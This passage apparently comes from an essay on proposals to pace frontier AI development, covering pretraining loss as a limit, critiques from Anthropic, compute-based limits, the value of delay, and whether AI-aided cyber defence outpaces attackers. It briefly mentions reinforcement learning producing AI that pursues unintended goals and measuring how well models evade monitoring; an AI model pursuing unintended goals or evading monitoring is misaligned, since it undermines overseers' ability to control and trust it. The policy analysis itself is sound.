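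Pachocki's main yardstick is *pretraining loss*. A language model begins its training by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. If p is the probability that it gave to the piece that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale:

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4.

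OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the broader case on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI can exceed people, and proof of adequate safeguards before it passes each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair if a company can decide for itself when to move a limit, but much less so if outsiders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

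Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea of pacing but objected to relying on loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

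Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to game, because a company could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. A company that obeyed the limit could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that pursues unintended goals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which limits its rivals accept, but the point about reinforcement learning is convincing because OpenAI's models illustrate it.

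Kaplan would also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants more attention to AI's role in building new models and to the quality of monitoring.

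A different approach is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies could avoid the limit by relabeling this work, so Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work than let real capability work escape (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). This makes the limit harder to evade but delays more of the benefits. All of these schemes also need the leading developers to agree, because a laboratory that slowed down alone might just lose its lead. Agreement is likely to be difficult, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

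Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends largely on how people use the time. Suppose that a one-year delay would forgo benefits worth 1% of a year's output, and that there is a 10% chance of a crisis costing 20%. If the delay alone cuts that chance to 6%, it saves 0.8% on average, which is less than it forgoes. If institutions also use the year to prepare and the chance falls to 4%, the average saving is 1.2%, and the delay is worthwhile. Slowing down and adapting therefore often complement each other. Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation should add to restrictions on AI, not replace them, and recommend releasing new models in stages to give society time to adjust.

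The pacing proposals do little to ensure that anyone outside the laboratories uses the extra time. Pachocki's condition for going further is that laboratories can understand and monitor their AI. A company could meet that condition while the benefits office still had no legal authority to pay displaced workers and electricity companies still took months to make urgent repairs. Limits tied to the readiness of such organisations would do more to prevent instability, but AI companies would probably resist having to wait for organisations they do not control.

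### Whether defence will keep up

If AI strengthened defences as fast as it created shocks, there would be much less need to slow down. The best evidence that it could comes from software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting an unknown flaw in 2025. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures about serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. Defenders used advanced AI to find these flaws and urgently began repairing them.

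But finding a flaw and writing a repair are only part of defence. In this invented example, attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day, and AI makes both of them ten times as fast at everything except installing the repair:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and fast installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers prepare an attack | 40 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Defenders write a repair | 20 days | 2 days | 2 days |
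| Customers install it | 30 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| Time open to attack | 10 days | 28 days | 1 day |

In the middle column, AI helps defenders finish 18 days sooner, yet their customers are exposed for almost three times as long. Customers become safer only if installation speeds up too. The claim that AI will favour defence is therefore most plausible for large software companies that can update their customers' systems automatically and safely, and least plausible for old equipment like the refrigeration modules in French supermarkets.

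Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, expects other dangerous capabilities to follow, each with its own rush to use the technology for defence before attackers use it. He thinks these efforts will inevitably overlap. If he is right, defenders could have enough staff to succeed at any one of them but not at several at once, as in the earlier calculation of overlapping shocks.

Defenders have less reason to be confident outside software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and agree to take it. AI can help with shocks that have no attacker, such as job losses, only as fast as governments and employers put it to use.

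The time systems stay open to attack after someone discovers a flaw is a better measure of progress than the number of repairs. If that time falls even for hospitals and local councils while attackers speed up, the hopeful view will have good support. Similar measures would work elsewhere, such as how long displaced workers wait for their first payment or how long a hospital takes to return to normal after an outage. The Australian figures are a reason for caution, because most of the government bodies that fell short in 2024 were not following existing security practices.
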